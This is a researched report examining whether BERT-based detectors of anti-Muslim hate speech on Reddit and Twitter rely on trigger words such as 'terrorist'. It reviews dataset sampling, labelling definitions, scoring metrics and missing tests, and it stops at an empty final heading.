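# Keyword reliance in deep-learning detectors of anti-Muslim hate speech

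## What the detectors do and how they are scored

Anti-Muslim hate speech attacks or demeans people for being Muslim. Social media platforms carry far more posts than people can check, so researchers have trained neural networks to find hate speech of this kind. These detectors label the text of a post hateful or not hateful, or in some designs grade its hostility. Several published detectors score around 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Mustafa, Dupart and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse*, attribute the success of one of them largely to easily flagged words such as "terrorist" and "hate". If they are right, its score is a poor guide to how well it would recognize hostility expressed in different words.

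Two invented posts show the problem. The first reads "Another headscarf family on our road. Time to sell up." It contains no slur or other word that a filter would list, yet the writer plainly regards Muslim neighbours as a blight. The second reads "The terrorist who shot my uncle at Friday prayers goes on trial today." A detector driven by words alone wrongly passes the first post. It also wrongly flags the second, because "terrorist" is a trigger word, meaning a word that the detector treats as strong evidence of hate. Both errors harm Muslims. Neural detectors can do better than this, but how much better they do is disputed.

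### From posts to a trained model

Building a detector starts with collecting posts. Hate speech is rare in ordinary traffic, so annotators given a random sample would read mostly harmless posts. Many researchers therefore search for posts containing chosen words. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 73 used keyword search, more than any other method. Aldreabi, Lee and Blackburn, in *Using Deep Learning to Detect Islamophobia on Reddit*, gathered 2,000 Reddit comments with a list of 23 search terms.

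Next, people label the posts according to a written guide. Two annotators labelled the Reddit comments independently, ending with 1,022 hateful and 977 non-hateful. The team then used 80% of the comments for training and 10% for checking progress during training, and held back the last 10%, about 200 comments, for a final test. Each part had the same balance of labels. A model that had only memorised its training comments would do badly on the final test. But Yin and Zubiaga (2021) point out in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* that this kind of test assumes that the training posts, the test posts and all future posts come from the same distribution.

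The model is usually BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Google trained it on English text from Wikipedia and books, mostly to predict blanked-out words, before anyone trained it on hateful posts. BERT splits a post into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, twelve in the common "base" version. Each layer updates the representation of every token using the tokens on both sides of it. The last layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token, which reflects the token's context. The vector for "terrorist" therefore differs between a post that calls Muslims terrorists and a post that mourns a terrorist's victims.

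Fine-tuning turns this general model into a detector. Researchers put a small classifier on top and show the whole thing labelled posts. They adjust its internal weights, 110 million of them in BERT's case, until its predictions move close to the annotators' labels. The simplest classifier looks at one vector only, which belongs to a special marker at the start of the post and stands for the post as a whole. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2019), in *A BERT-Based Transfer Learning Approach for Hate Speech Detection*, compared this with heavier designs, two of which the Reddit team later took up:

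- An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the vectors from BERT's last layer one after another, in both directions, and carries a running memory along. The classifier sees the final state of that memory, so it draws on every token in order.
- A CNN (convolutional neural network) takes the output of all the layers. It slides a window three tokens wide along the post and keeps only the strongest response from each layer.

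On a Twitter collection labelled for racism and sexism, the plain classifier reached an F1 (a combined measure of accuracy, defined below) of 81%, the LSTM 86% and the CNN 88%. On a second collection, labelled for hateful and offensive tweets, they scored 91%, 92% and 92%. The extra layer clearly helped on the first collection but made little difference on the second. The Reddit team got their best result, 0.92, with the CNN.

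A layer that keeps only the strongest response from a three-token window detects phrases to some extent. But its input vectors already carry context from the rest of the post, so nobody can tell from the design alone whether a detector relies on single words. Text preparation may matter as much. The Reddit team removed punctuation before training, which strips the quotation marks from an insult that a commenter quotes to condemn it.

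### Reading the scores

Every score in this field comes from counting a detector's right and wrong decisions. *Detecting weak and strong Islamophobic hate speech on social media* (Vidgen and Yasseri, 2018) gives a real example. Its detector was a support vector machine, an older type of model, but the scores are calculated the same way for any model. The detector was run on 109,488 tweets from 45 far-right accounts, and three annotators then labelled 300 of those tweets without seeing its decisions. The detector graded hostile tweets as weak or strong. With those two grades merged, the counts fit in a small table called a confusion matrix.

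| | Detector: hostile | Detector: not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: hostile | 174 | 9 | 183 |
| Annotators: not hostile | 26 | 91 | 117 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 300 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hostile, here 174 out of 200, or 0.87. Recall is the share of hostile posts that the detector flagged, here 174 out of 183, or 0.95. Flagging more posts tends to raise recall but lower precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either of them is low. In this example it is 0.91.

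For comparison, a rule that flagged all 300 tweets would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.61, for an F1 of 0.76. Much of a high F1 can therefore come from hostile posts being common in the sample.

Macro-F1 guards against this by calculating F1 for each class separately and taking the plain average, so a small class counts as much as a large one. In the table, the "not hostile" class has a precision of 0.91, a recall of 0.78 and an F1 of 0.84. Averaging that F1 with the hostile class's F1 gives a macro-F1 of 0.87. The flag-everything rule misclassifies every tweet that is not hostile, so its macro-F1 drops to 0.38.

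An F1 score weighted by class size can hide poor performance on a small class. Mozafari and colleagues reported a weighted F1 of 92% for their best model on their second Twitter collection. The model labelled 63% of the hateful test tweets as merely offensive, but this barely lowered the score because only 142 of the 2,475 test tweets were hateful.

The mix of posts in the test set also affects the scores. Vidgen and Yasseri drew 100 tweets from each of the detector's three grades, although it had graded more than half of the full collection as harmless. Reweighting the counts to match the full collection lowers precision from 0.87 to about 0.83 and recall from 0.95 to about 0.89, even though the detector's decisions are unchanged.

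All of these measures take the annotators' labels as the truth. To show that the labels deserve it, researchers report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The Reddit annotators reached 0.955. Their labels split almost evenly, so they would have agreed about half the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.955 implies they agreed on roughly 98% of comments. This is very good, perhaps surprisingly so for such a delicate judgement. But kappa measures only how consistently two people applied a guide. The Reddit guide counted attacks on the character of Islam's religious figures as hate, and two annotators could follow that instruction perfectly even if a third person thought it was a mistake.

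### What counts as hate against Muslims

The disagreement over that instruction stems from the definition of Islamophobia. Vidgen and Yasseri started from the political scientist Erik Bleich's definition, "indiscriminate negative attitudes or emotions directed at Islam or Muslims", and adapted it to cover any content that expresses "indiscriminate negativity against Islam or Muslims". Several later projects borrowed their wording. They conceded that Islamophobia is what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, one with many definitions and little agreement about its core.

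The words "indiscriminate" and "Islam" cause most of the problems with the definition. "Indiscriminate" is presumably meant to exclude reasoned criticism, but each annotator has to decide when criticism stops being reasoned. Including "Islam" makes contempt for a doctrine count as hate even when the writer bears Muslims no ill will. Aldreabi and Blackburn (2023), in *Enhancing Automated Hate Speech Detection*, therefore narrowed the definition to negativity "against Muslims". They appealed to the freedom to criticise religion, which the First Amendment protects in the United States, and worried that a broad detector might silence ex-Muslims, atheists, feminists and gay users, who often write angrily about Islamic teaching. In a set of 2,000 Reddit comments, the narrower wording reduced the number labelled hateful from 1,022 to 520.

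In *Toward Inclusivity*, Aldreabi, Chhangani and colleagues (2024) went further by giving criticism its own class. They relabelled the original Reddit comments as general discussion (979), criticism of Islamic teachings or figures (659) and comments against Muslims (362). The last two classes total 1,021, almost exactly the number that the first project had labelled hateful. The team did not publish a comment-by-comment comparison, but well over half of the comments labelled hateful in the original training data appear to have been criticism of the religion.

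The narrow definition also has a drawback, because people do attack Muslims by attacking Islam. Mustafa and colleagues describe insults to Muhammad and distortions of the word "Islam" as ways of demeaning believers. In 2018, a group of British MPs instead called Islamophobia "a type of racism that targets expressions of Muslimness or perceived Muslimness", as quoted in The Conversation. Their definition focuses on how people treat those they take to be Muslim.

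In March 2026 the British government adopted its own definition of "anti-Muslim hostility", which is not legally binding. Reuters' *UK sets new definition of anti-Muslim hostility* (2026) says it followed years of political deadlock. Humanists UK (2026) praised the definition for protecting speech critical of Islam as a religion. The sociologist Nasar Meer was less positive, and in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2026) he found it strongest on overt hostility and weakest on structural racism. For *No anti-Muslim hostility tsar six months after government pledge*, Jeraj (2026) contacted the ten English councils with the largest Muslim shares of population and found that one had adopted the new definition and two were using others.

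Some critics conclude that nobody should automate the task. Boddington (2019), in *The automated speech police*, argued that hate speech and Islamophobia are both "subjective and hard to pin down" and that handing their detection to computers makes matters worse. The premise that both are subjective is hard to dispute. It doesn't make every detector useless, but it does mean that a detector's score is of little use to anyone who hasn't seen the labelling guide. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 23 report no definition. From here on, anti-Muslim hate speech means hostility to people for being Muslim, except where a study used a broader definition.

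### Two meanings of "implicit"

Papers on hate speech also use "implicit" in two ways. It can describe hostility that the reader has to infer because no single word reveals it, as in the post about the headscarf family, or it can mean mild hostility. Mustafa and colleagues conflate the two when they present a "weak hate" category as a way to address implicit forms of prejudice.

How hostile a post is does not determine whether it contains trigger words. One of Vidgen and Yasseri's examples of weak hostility is a post that shares news of a terrorist attack and stresses that the attacker was Muslim. Such a post very likely contains the word "terrorist". By contrast, "They should all be on boats by Christmas", posted under a photograph of a mosque, calls for mass expulsion in words that no filter would list. A test that used weak posts to see whether a detector can manage without trigger words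 would therefore include some posts that contain them.

In this report, implicit hostility means hostility that the reader must infer because no trigger word signals it, however severe it is. Overt hostility is stated in words that signal it by themselves. Coded slurs, such as a respelling of "Muslim" that works in a word for filth, don't fit neatly into either category. A reader who knows the slur finds it as overt as any other insult, but a word list compiled before the slur came into use won't include it.

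## The Reddit detectors and the charge that they rely on keywords

Mustafa and colleagues criticize a detector that Aldreabi and Blackburn presented at a conference in November 2023. They acknowledge that it does well on overt hostility, but say this success is "largely due" to "easily flaggable keywords like terrorist or hate". They make this claim in one sentence of a literature review and ran no experiment on the detector. They instead tested whether the large language model GPT-4 understands coded slurs.

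The latest version of their paper cites *Islamophobia content detection using natural language processing* (2023), by Jaleel and colleagues, in support of the sentence. The citation follows the remark that such words are easy to flag as offensive, and may be meant to support only that remark. Mustafa and colleagues mention no test of the Reddit detector by Jaleel's team. Their referencing here is not careful, because the next sentence credits Vidgen and Yasseri's study of far-right tweets to someone else.

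A few lines before making the charge, Mustafa and colleagues list recurring themes from three earlier studies, including Aldreabi and Blackburn's. Each theme is a few words, such as "kill" and "rape" for violence, or "Taliban" and "terrorist" for global conflict. Mustafa and colleagues probably inferred how the detector works from such word lists, but Aldreabi and Blackburn's words describe the comments the detector flagged.

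The charge could mean that most of the hateful comments in the data contain obvious words and that a simple word list would score nearly as well as the detector. It could also mean that the detector classifies comments by those words and would fail without them. One can be true without the other, since a neural detector may use much more than single words even on comments that a word list could classify.

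### The comments and their labels

Both Reddit papers report the same label counts for 2,000 comments, so they evidently use the same dataset. In the first, from May 2023, Aldreabi and colleagues describe their 23 search terms as a mix of positive, negative and neutral. Most are everyday religious vocabulary, such as "Quran", "halal", "mosque" and "alhamdulillah" (praise be to God). Six are associated with militancy: "terrorists", "extremist", "jihad", "Taliban", "ISIS" and "Osama". Mustafa and colleagues name two words, "terrorist" and "hate". The search terms include the first, in the plural, but not the second.

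The labelling guide associated the word "terrorist" with the hateful label. Annotators marked a comment as hateful if it attacked religious figures, called Muslims terrorists or extremists, or advocated banning Muslims from a country or from practising their religion. They marked discussions of Islamic practices, miracles, teachings and history as harmless.

A detector that associated "terrorists" with hate was therefore partly correct. The word is a shortcut only where it appears without accusing Muslims of terrorism, as in a comment about a trial or an attack on a mosque. Neither paper breaks the labels down by search term, so it is unknown how often that happened. The harmless comments may also have made the task easier. If most hateful comments were about terrorism and most harmless ones were about miracles and diet, a detector could sort them by subject without recognizing hostility.

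For the November paper, relabelling under the narrow definition, which excludes criticism of the religion, (kappa 0.92) left 520 hateful comments and about 1,480 harmless ones. Aldreabi and Blackburn kept only 709 of the harmless comments to bring the two classes closer in size. They then trained three designs under each definition. The simplest puts an MLP (multilayer perceptron, here a plain two-layer network) on top of BERT, and the other two use a CNN and an LSTM respectively.

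| Design on top of BERT | F1, broad definition | F1, narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| CNN | 0.92 | 0.885 |
| LSTM | 0.895 | 0.72 |

### What such small test sets can show

The final tests used about 200 comments under the broad definition and 123 under the narrow one. Samples of this size leave a wide margin of error. For a share p measured on n comments, the 95% margin is roughly

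margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

F1 is not exactly a proportion, but the formula gives a reasonable estimate of its margin of error. Under the broad definition, the CNN scored 0.92 with a margin of about 4 points either way, so its true score could plausibly lie between 0.88 and 0.96. Under the narrow definition, it scored 0.885 with a margin of about 6 points, which gives a range of 0.83 to 0.94. The difference between the two scores could easily be due to chance, and so could the CNN's lead over the LSTM under the broad definition, which comes to about five comments.

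The MLP's poor result is weak evidence against the charge, because even a simple design should have found the keywords if a few words determined most of the labels. But Aldreabi and Blackburn may have trained it too little. Ten passes through 1,600 comments in batches of 32 make 500 updates, and their learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was one millionth. Aldreabi used a rate twenty times as high for a later detector.

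The CNN's precision and recall under the broad definition are both 0.92, apparently averaged over the hateful and harmless classes. In a test set of about 102 hateful and 98 harmless comments, these scores are consistent with about eight missed hateful comments and eight false alarms. So either few of the hateful comments lacked trigger words, or the detector caught most of those that did. The charge that it relies on keywords can be true only if few hateful comments lacked them, and nobody has published a count of those comments.

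### Half the labels, nearly all the flags

The most suggestive evidence for the charge comes from a larger run, in which Aldreabi and Blackburn applied both CNN detectors to 200,000 Reddit comments that contained "Islam" or "Muslim". The narrow definition had cut the number of comments labelled hateful by 49%, from 1,022 to 520, but the narrow detector flagged only 4% fewer comments than the broad one (49,383 compared with 51,492).

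If the number of flags had fallen in proportion to the number of labels, the narrow detector would have flagged about 26,000 comments, but it flagged nearly twice as many. Two detectors would produce this pattern if they responded to the same trigger words regardless of which definition the annotators used.

Other explanations are also possible. The larger collection came from two search terms instead of 23, and it may contain less criticism of the religion. Dropping half of the harmless comments also raised the hateful share of the narrow detector's data from 26% to 42%, which tends to make a detector more likely to flag comments.

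Ordinary errors may matter most. The share of comments that a detector flags depends on its mistakes as well as on prevalence, the share that really are hateful:

flagged share = recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

Suppose that the broad detector classifies 92% of each class correctly in the larger collection, and the narrow detector 88.5%. Their flags would then correspond to about 42,000 hateful comments under the broad definition and 34,000 under the narrow one, a fall of 19%. If the narrow detector classifies only 83% correctly, the bottom of its margin of error, the estimated fall is 45%, close to the fall in the labels, and about 30,000 of its 49,383 flags would be false alarms.

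The 4% figure suggests that the narrow detector flags too much, but it can't show that trigger words are the reason. Aldreabi and Blackburn, unlike Vidgen and Yasseri, don't report checking a sample of these decisions by hand. Such a check would have shown how many of the flags were wrong.

Their figures for individual subreddits, Reddit's topical forums, are more informative than the total. They singled out forums where people often criticise Islam as a religion, and subtracting the figures for four of these from the totals gives the figures for the rest of Reddit.

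| Subreddit | Flags, broad detector | Flags, narrow detector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/exmuslim | 4,284 | 2,997 | −30% |
| r/atheism | 623 | 390 | −37% |
| r/askgaybros | 431 | 277 | −36% |
| r/DebateReligion | 373 | 89 | −76% |
| All others | 45,781 | 45,630 | −0.3% |
| Total | 51,492 | 49,383 | −4% |

Nearly the whole fall took place in these four forums, which account for only 11% of the broad detector's flags. This counts against the simplest version of the charge, because a detector that relied only on words like "terrorist" and "hate" would be unlikely to drop three quarters of its flags in r/DebateReligion and almost none elsewhere. The new labels evidently changed what the detector responds to, and did so in the forums where Aldreabi and Blackburn wanted a change.

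But a change in vocabulary could also explain that. Among the comments that the broad detector flagged, Aldreabi and Blackburn found a group of 3,235 marked by words such as "quran", "prophet" and "hadith", but they found no such group among those the narrow detector flagged. After annotators moved criticism of scripture into the harmless class, the narrow detector could have learned to treat scriptural words as a sign that a comment is harmless. It would then flag fewer comments wherever people quote the Quran, even if it could not tell an argument about a verse from contempt for Muslims.

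Two forums about mixed martial arts, r/ufc and r/MMA, rank second and third for both detectors, after r/exmuslim. Aldreabi and Blackburn don't discuss why. A likely reason is Islam Makhachev, a champion in the UFC (the sport's leading promotion), whose first name matches one of the two search terms. Fans who write that Islam will kill his next opponent are talking about a fight, but a detector that responds to "Islam" and "kill" would flag their comments. Some of the comments may be real abuse, since Makhachev is a Muslim. Anyone with the data could check by reading a hundred of them.

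### The words in the flagged comments

The Reddit researchers used topic modelling to see what the detectors had picked out. Their method, non-negative matrix factorization, takes a table of how prominent each word is in each comment and finds sets of words that tend to occur together. The researchers list each set, or "topic", by its leading words and give the number of comments that belong to it.

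The word lists for comments flagged by the narrow detector fit the charge quite well. "Hate" is a leading word in three of the eight topics, which together hold 21,378 of the 27,289 comments that the lists cover. One of the three also features "kill" and "terrorists". Another topic, with 656 comments, is mostly pornographic vocabulary, including terms typical of adverts for paid content. Crude words may have been enough to trigger the detector there, although some of the comments may well demean Muslim women. In the May paper, which applied the original detector to 40,000 comments, "terrorists" and "extremist" appear only in the topics of flagged comments.

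The largest topic among the comments that the narrow detector left unflagged has "kill", "death" and "murder" among its leading words. It contains 5,169 comments and seems to cover arguments about violence against gay people. The May paper also has an unflagged topic with "kill", "sharia" and "isis". So violent words do not trigger a flag by themselves. This does not show that the same is true of "hate" and "terrorist", the two words that Mustafa and colleagues name, because neither appears in any topic that the researchers published for unflagged comments.

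Even so, the topic words in flagged comments cannot show why a detector flagged them. People who attack Muslims do write "hate" and "terrorists", so even a perfect detector would flag many comments containing these words. Testing whether the words affect a detector's decisions would require knowing how many comments containing them it did not flag, and whether it would still flag the ones it did if the words were removed.

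In the May paper, Aldreabi and colleagues noted that "wear", "hijab", "women" and "cover" appear in both flagged and unflagged topics. In the November paper, the flagged hijab topic also includes "rape" and "oppress". The word lists would be the same whether the detector recognized hostile comments about Muslim dress from their context or only reacted to those two words.

Aldreabi and Blackburn also read too much into the lists, but in their detector's favor. They conclude that their narrow detector "accurately recognizes" discussions of Islamic law, marriage and leaving the faith as harmless, because these subjects appear among the unflagged comments. But hateful comments about Islamic marriage would use much the same vocabulary, so any the detector missed would have ended up in the same topic.

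The November paper also contains a piece of evidence against the charge that Aldreabi and Blackburn misread. They scored the comments with Perspective, a Google tool that rates how toxic a text seems on a scale from 0 to 1, and plotted the share of comments at or below each score. The area under this curve was 0.801 for the broad detector's flags and 0.848 for the narrow detector's. They took the larger area to mean greater toxicity. In fact a curve with a large area under it has risen early, which means that most scores are low. For scores between 0 and 1,

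mean score = 1 − area under the curve

The comments that the broad detector flagged therefore averaged about 0.20, compared with 0.12 for those it passed. For the narrow detector, the averages were about 0.15 and 0.13. If the published areas are right, the comments that the narrow detector flagged were barely more toxic in tone than the ones it passed. For comparison, Mustafa and colleagues report a mean of 0.67 on the same tool for their sample of anti-Muslim posts, which came from a collection that began with searches for slurs.

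A detector that relied on openly abusive words should have flagged comments with much higher toxicity scores than these. The scores may be low because the detector caught a good deal of politely worded hostility, or because it flagged thousands of harmless comments by mistake. A detector could also rely heavily on the word "terrorist" without flagging comments that score high for toxicity, since the word is not rude.

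### Later work on the same comments

Two papers from 2024 come closer to testing the charge, though neither was designed to. *Toward Inclusivity*, by Aldreabi and colleagues, gives criticism of Islam its own class and compares neural detectors with older methods that use only the words in a post and their prominence, not their order. One of these older methods, a support vector machine using word weights, reached an F1 of 0.86, the same as BERT. The best neural models, HateBERT and DeBERTa, reached 0.88.

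That is good evidence that a model can get most of its score on this task from vocabulary alone. It doesn't prove that the detectors rely on keywords, because the support vector machine could use every word in the collection and may have relied as much on "Ramadan" and "hadith" as on "terrorist". The team also seems to have pooled the 2,000 Reddit comments with 4,477 tweets, and it published no separate score for Reddit. The result may therefore reflect the tweets more than the Reddit comments.

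The comparison was also somewhat unfair to BERT. Before training any of the models, the team deleted stop words (common function words), which removed much of the context that gives BERT its advantage over a word counter. Standard stop-word lists include "not", "all" and "are", so "not all Muslims are terrorists" and "all Muslims are terrorists" both become "Muslims terrorists".

*Beyond Binary*, a second paper, is nominally about hostility expressed without obvious words. Aldreabi, Harahsheh and colleagues (2024) relabelled Reddit comments and tweets into three classes, one of which they called "implicit or mild" Islamophobia. Their HateBERT detector correctly classified 143 of the 144 test posts in this class. On its face, this result refutes the idea that such detectors miss implicit hostility.

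But the class also includes posts with trigger words. One of the team's examples is "All Muslims are terrorists since childhood", which any word list containing "terrorists" would catch. Annotators put it in this class because it is a stereotype. A high score on the class could therefore come entirely from posts with obvious words.

The result is also suspiciously good. Across all three classes, the detector matched the labels on 479 of 482 posts. The three annotators agreed much less often, especially about Reddit, where their kappa was 0.74. In a finer test with six subclasses, which Aldreabi and colleagues also published and which appears to use the same 482 posts, the detector put 9 of the 144 "implicit or mild" posts into a harmless subclass. They trained the detector on the six subclasses before merging them into three. If they made a new split between training and test posts after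 the first stage, the detector could have seen some of the final test posts during training, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

### The missing tests

The charge is a reasonable suspicion about this detector, but "largely" is a claim about quantity and nobody has measured the quantity. Three tests would do so, and neither the Reddit papers nor Mustafa and colleagues report any of them:

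- **A word-list baseline.** Flag every test comment that contains a word from a fixed list, and calculate the F1. If the list scored 0.85 where the CNN scored 0.92, the claim about the data would be right. A score near 0.6 would sink it.
- **Word deletion.** Remove words such as "terrorists" and "hate" from comments that the detector flags, and count how many decisions change. This tests the detector itself.
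- **A separate score for implicit hostility.** Measure recall on only those hateful comments that contain no trigger word.

The first two tests, a word-list baseline and word deletion, would take very little work. The baseline needs only the Reddit comments, which Aldreabi and colleagues describe as publicly available. Word deletion also needs the trained detector, or a new one trained with the published method.

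The test of implicit hostility would take more work because the original test set is too small. If 20 of its about 102 hateful comments lacked trigger words and the detector caught half of those 20, the margin of error for its recall on them would be about 22 percentage points either way. A useful estimate would require several hundred hateful comments without trigger words, and searching for trigger words is a poor way to find them.

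## How trigger words enter the data and become what the model learns

A random sample would include hateful posts whatever words they used, but such posts are so rare that finding enough of them is expensive. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 random tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average, 0.7% were hateful. In India, 1.7% were hateful, and 41% of those were religious hate, mostly against Muslims. At that rate, annotators would have to read more than 140,000 random Indian tweets to find 1,000 that attacked people for their religion. For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) paid about $5,000 to have three workers label each of 9,667 tweets. At that price, finding the 1,000 hateful tweets would cost over $70,000.

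Researchers avoid this cost by picking out posts that are likely to be hateful. How they pick them largely determines which words a model later associates with hate.

### Searching by keyword

When researchers collect posts by searching for chosen words, hateful posts without those words never reach the annotators. The post about the headscarf family would match a search for "headscarf", but not one for "Muslim", "mosque" or "terrorist". Annotators can reject harmless posts that matched the search, but labelling more of its results would not add the hateful posts it missed.

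Rahman and colleagues tried to measure how much hate speech keyword searches miss. They built their own dataset without a keyword filter. For every 100 hateful tweets in it that contained a word from two public lists of slurs and swear words, they found another 15 or so that contained none. They put the figure at zero for four datasets built by keyword search, reasoning that such datasets contain only tweets with listed words.

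That is probably wrong for one of the four, the widely used Twitter collection that Waseem and Hovy (2016) labelled for racism and sexism in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* Only a few of their 17 search terms were slurs. Others named subjects, such as "immigrant", "islam terrorism", "arab terror" and "MKR", the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist abuse. A hateful tweet could get into this collection without a slur if it was about one of these subjects.

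A search term can become a trigger word when researchers combine several searches that bring in different proportions of hateful posts. If they searched only for "terrorist", every post in their dataset would contain it, and the word could not help a model tell hateful posts from harmless ones. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) found that "WomenAgainstFeminism" tended to appear in abusive tweets in Waseem and Hovy's data and "gamergate" in harmless ones, though both were search terms. The Reddit list, which mixes "terrorists" with "halal", would have the same effect if the first term brought in a higher proportion of hateful comments than the second.

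Word lists also go out of date. *HALTT* (2026), a paper on how hateful vocabulary changes, cites evidence that fixed keyword filters miss new slurs and deliberate misspellings. A post with a coded slur therefore enters a dataset only if it also contains a word on the list.

### Collecting from hashtags and accounts

Researchers can also collect posts from sources where they expect to find hate. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 26 drew on particular pages or forums and 25 on particular users, often combined with a keyword search. These methods can capture hostile posts that contain none of the listed keywords, but they also tie the hateful label to the writing habits of a few people.

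The 1,972 tweets that Waseem and Hovy labelled racist came from only nine users, and Wiegand and colleagues found that a single account had written 99% of them. The most frequent words in these tweets include "islam", "muslims", "mohammed", "religion" and "prophet". Waseem and Hovy note that people need these words to discuss Islam. A model trained on their dataset may have learned little about racism beyond the topics one person tweeted about.

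People also use hostile hashtags to oppose them. The British Academy's *Contesting #stopIslam* examined the most retweeted tweets with that hashtag and found that most opposed anti-Muslim hatred. Many rejected the link between Islam and terrorism. Researchers who treat the hashtag as proof of hate will mislabel these tweets. Reading each tweet lets annotators label them correctly, and they then become some of the most useful examples in the collection, because they are harmless but full of words that usually accompany hostility.

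### Six datasets compared

Wiegand and colleagues compared six datasets of abusive language, a category that also includes insults unrelated to any group. The builders of three datasets started from a random sample and raised the share of abuse, for example by adding comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. The builders of the other three collected posts on topics they had chosen. Wiegand and colleagues counted the abusive posts that contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words. They then trained the same classifier on each dataset and tested it on held-out posts from that dataset and on the other five.

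| Dataset | Sampling | Abusive posts with a listed word | Macro-F1, same dataset | Macro-F1, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Boosted random | 77% | 0.88 | 0.60–0.86 |
| Twitter, general | Boosted random | 76% | 0.87 | 0.61–0.85 |
| Mixed sources | Boosted random | 65% | 0.83 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Mixed sources, mainly antisemitism | By topic | 51% | 0.72 | 0.49–0.62 |
| Twitter, racism and sexism | By topic | 44% | 0.80 | 0.53–0.62 |
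| Facebook | By topic | 33% | 0.70 | 0.56–0.69 |

The datasets built around topics contained less overt abuse than the others. Keyword sampling fills a dataset with slurs when the search terms are slurs, but a topic search collects posts by people arguing about the topic.

The classifiers still learned to rely on words, though unexpected ones. In Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "football" and "announcer", because many of the sexist tweets complained about women commentating on football. Wiegand and colleagues took the classifier trained on those tweets and tested it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but at most about 5% were. Deleting 25 such topic words from the dataset lowered the classifier's F1 from 0.80 to 0.75, and deleting the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 0.76.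 In the Facebook dataset, common Arabic names were strongly associated with abuse.

A trigger word need not sound hostile. "Terrorist" is a harder case than "football" because it names a topic and is also an accusation that people make against Muslims.

The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. Classifiers trained on one of the three boosted random datasets scored between 0.70 and 0.86 on the other two, but no classifier trained on a topic-based dataset reached 0.70 on any other dataset. Some of this loss must come from differences in what each team counted as abuse, which changing the sampling method would not fix.

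Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, objected that the six datasets also came from different websites. They drew both kinds of sample from the same source, first from Wikipedia comments and then from comments on the Civil Comments platform. Topic sampling again made abuse harder to detect. F1 for the abusive class fell from 0.66 to 0.52 on Wikipedia and from 0.34 to 0.29 on Civil Comments. But the gap between the two websites was larger than either fall, and they concluded that the source of the text matters more than the sampling. They described the effect of sampling as about 1%, which seems too low, because macro-F1, the measure that Wiegand and colleagues used, fell by about 7 points on Wikipedia and 3 on Civil Comments.

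Razo and Kübler also cast doubt on the counts of overt abuse. With the longest version of Wiegand's lexicon, which has nearly 3,000 entries, 91% of the abusive Wikipedia comments contained a listed word, but so did 77% of the harmless ones. With a list of 151 words that native speakers had checked, the figures were 64% and 15%. When Razo and Kübler used this shorter list, topic sampling did not reduce the share of overt abuse at either source. The low shares in the topic-based datasets may therefore be due more to the source of the posts than to topic sampling.

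### Collecting without a list of hateful words

Later teams tried to collect hate speech more evenly. Rahman and colleagues borrowed pooling, a method from research on search engines. They took a large random sample of tweets, ran models trained on five older datasets over it, and sent annotators a random selection of the tweets that at least one model rated as likely to be hateful. Annotators judged 14% of these hateful, far more than in a random sample. Rahman and colleagues admit that this approach relies on the older datasets and may carry over their biases. Researchers had built those datasets largely by keyword search, so models trained on them may pick out the same vocabulary.

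Kulkarni, Masud and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks*, avoided hateful search words. They collected 51,367 tweets about seven political subjects, including Brexit and the 2020 Delhi riots, and had annotators label each one hateful, offensive, provocative or neutral. Hateful and neutral tweets about the same events used much the same words. The divergence between their word frequencies was 0.118, on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.347 and 0.319 for two well-known collections that began with lists of hate words.

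Such data are hard to learn from. A simple model that counts words and short phrases reached an F1 of only 0.20 on the hateful class, and a multilingual version of BERT reached 0.28. The four categories partly explain the low scores, since the annotators often disagreed about what was provocative. Still, the absence of easy words was not enough to make BERT good at reading context.

Training on Kulkarni and colleagues' tweets helped the simple model somewhat on other data. They measured how often it ranked a hateful post above a harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.65 and 0.61 when trained on their tweets and tested on two other collections focused on India, but only 0.51 and 0.55 when trained on those collections and tested on their tweets. *Implicitly abusive language*, a later position paper from Wiegand's group, argues for going further, with a separate dataset for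 each subtype of implicit abuse.

Researchers who reuse an old dataset inherit its biases. In 2022 a team presented a detector of anti-Muslim hate speech trained on tweets from several public datasets. Both the Islamophobic tweets and the harmless ones were about Islam, which was sensible because the word "Islam" alone could not then separate the two classes. But the team had only 1,032 tweets for training and 258 for testing, and the network had over two million adjustable weights.

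The detector, a CNN followed by an LSTM, had an accuracy of 90.13%, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points. The team varied the network's layers and the number of training tweets, so their experiments can't show which words the detector relied on. If most of the hateful tweets came from one source dataset and most of the harmless ones from another, the detector could have scored well by telling the sources apart. Many of the hateful tweets may also have come from Waseem and Hovy's dataset, and one person wrote nearly all of those.

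### Labels that follow words

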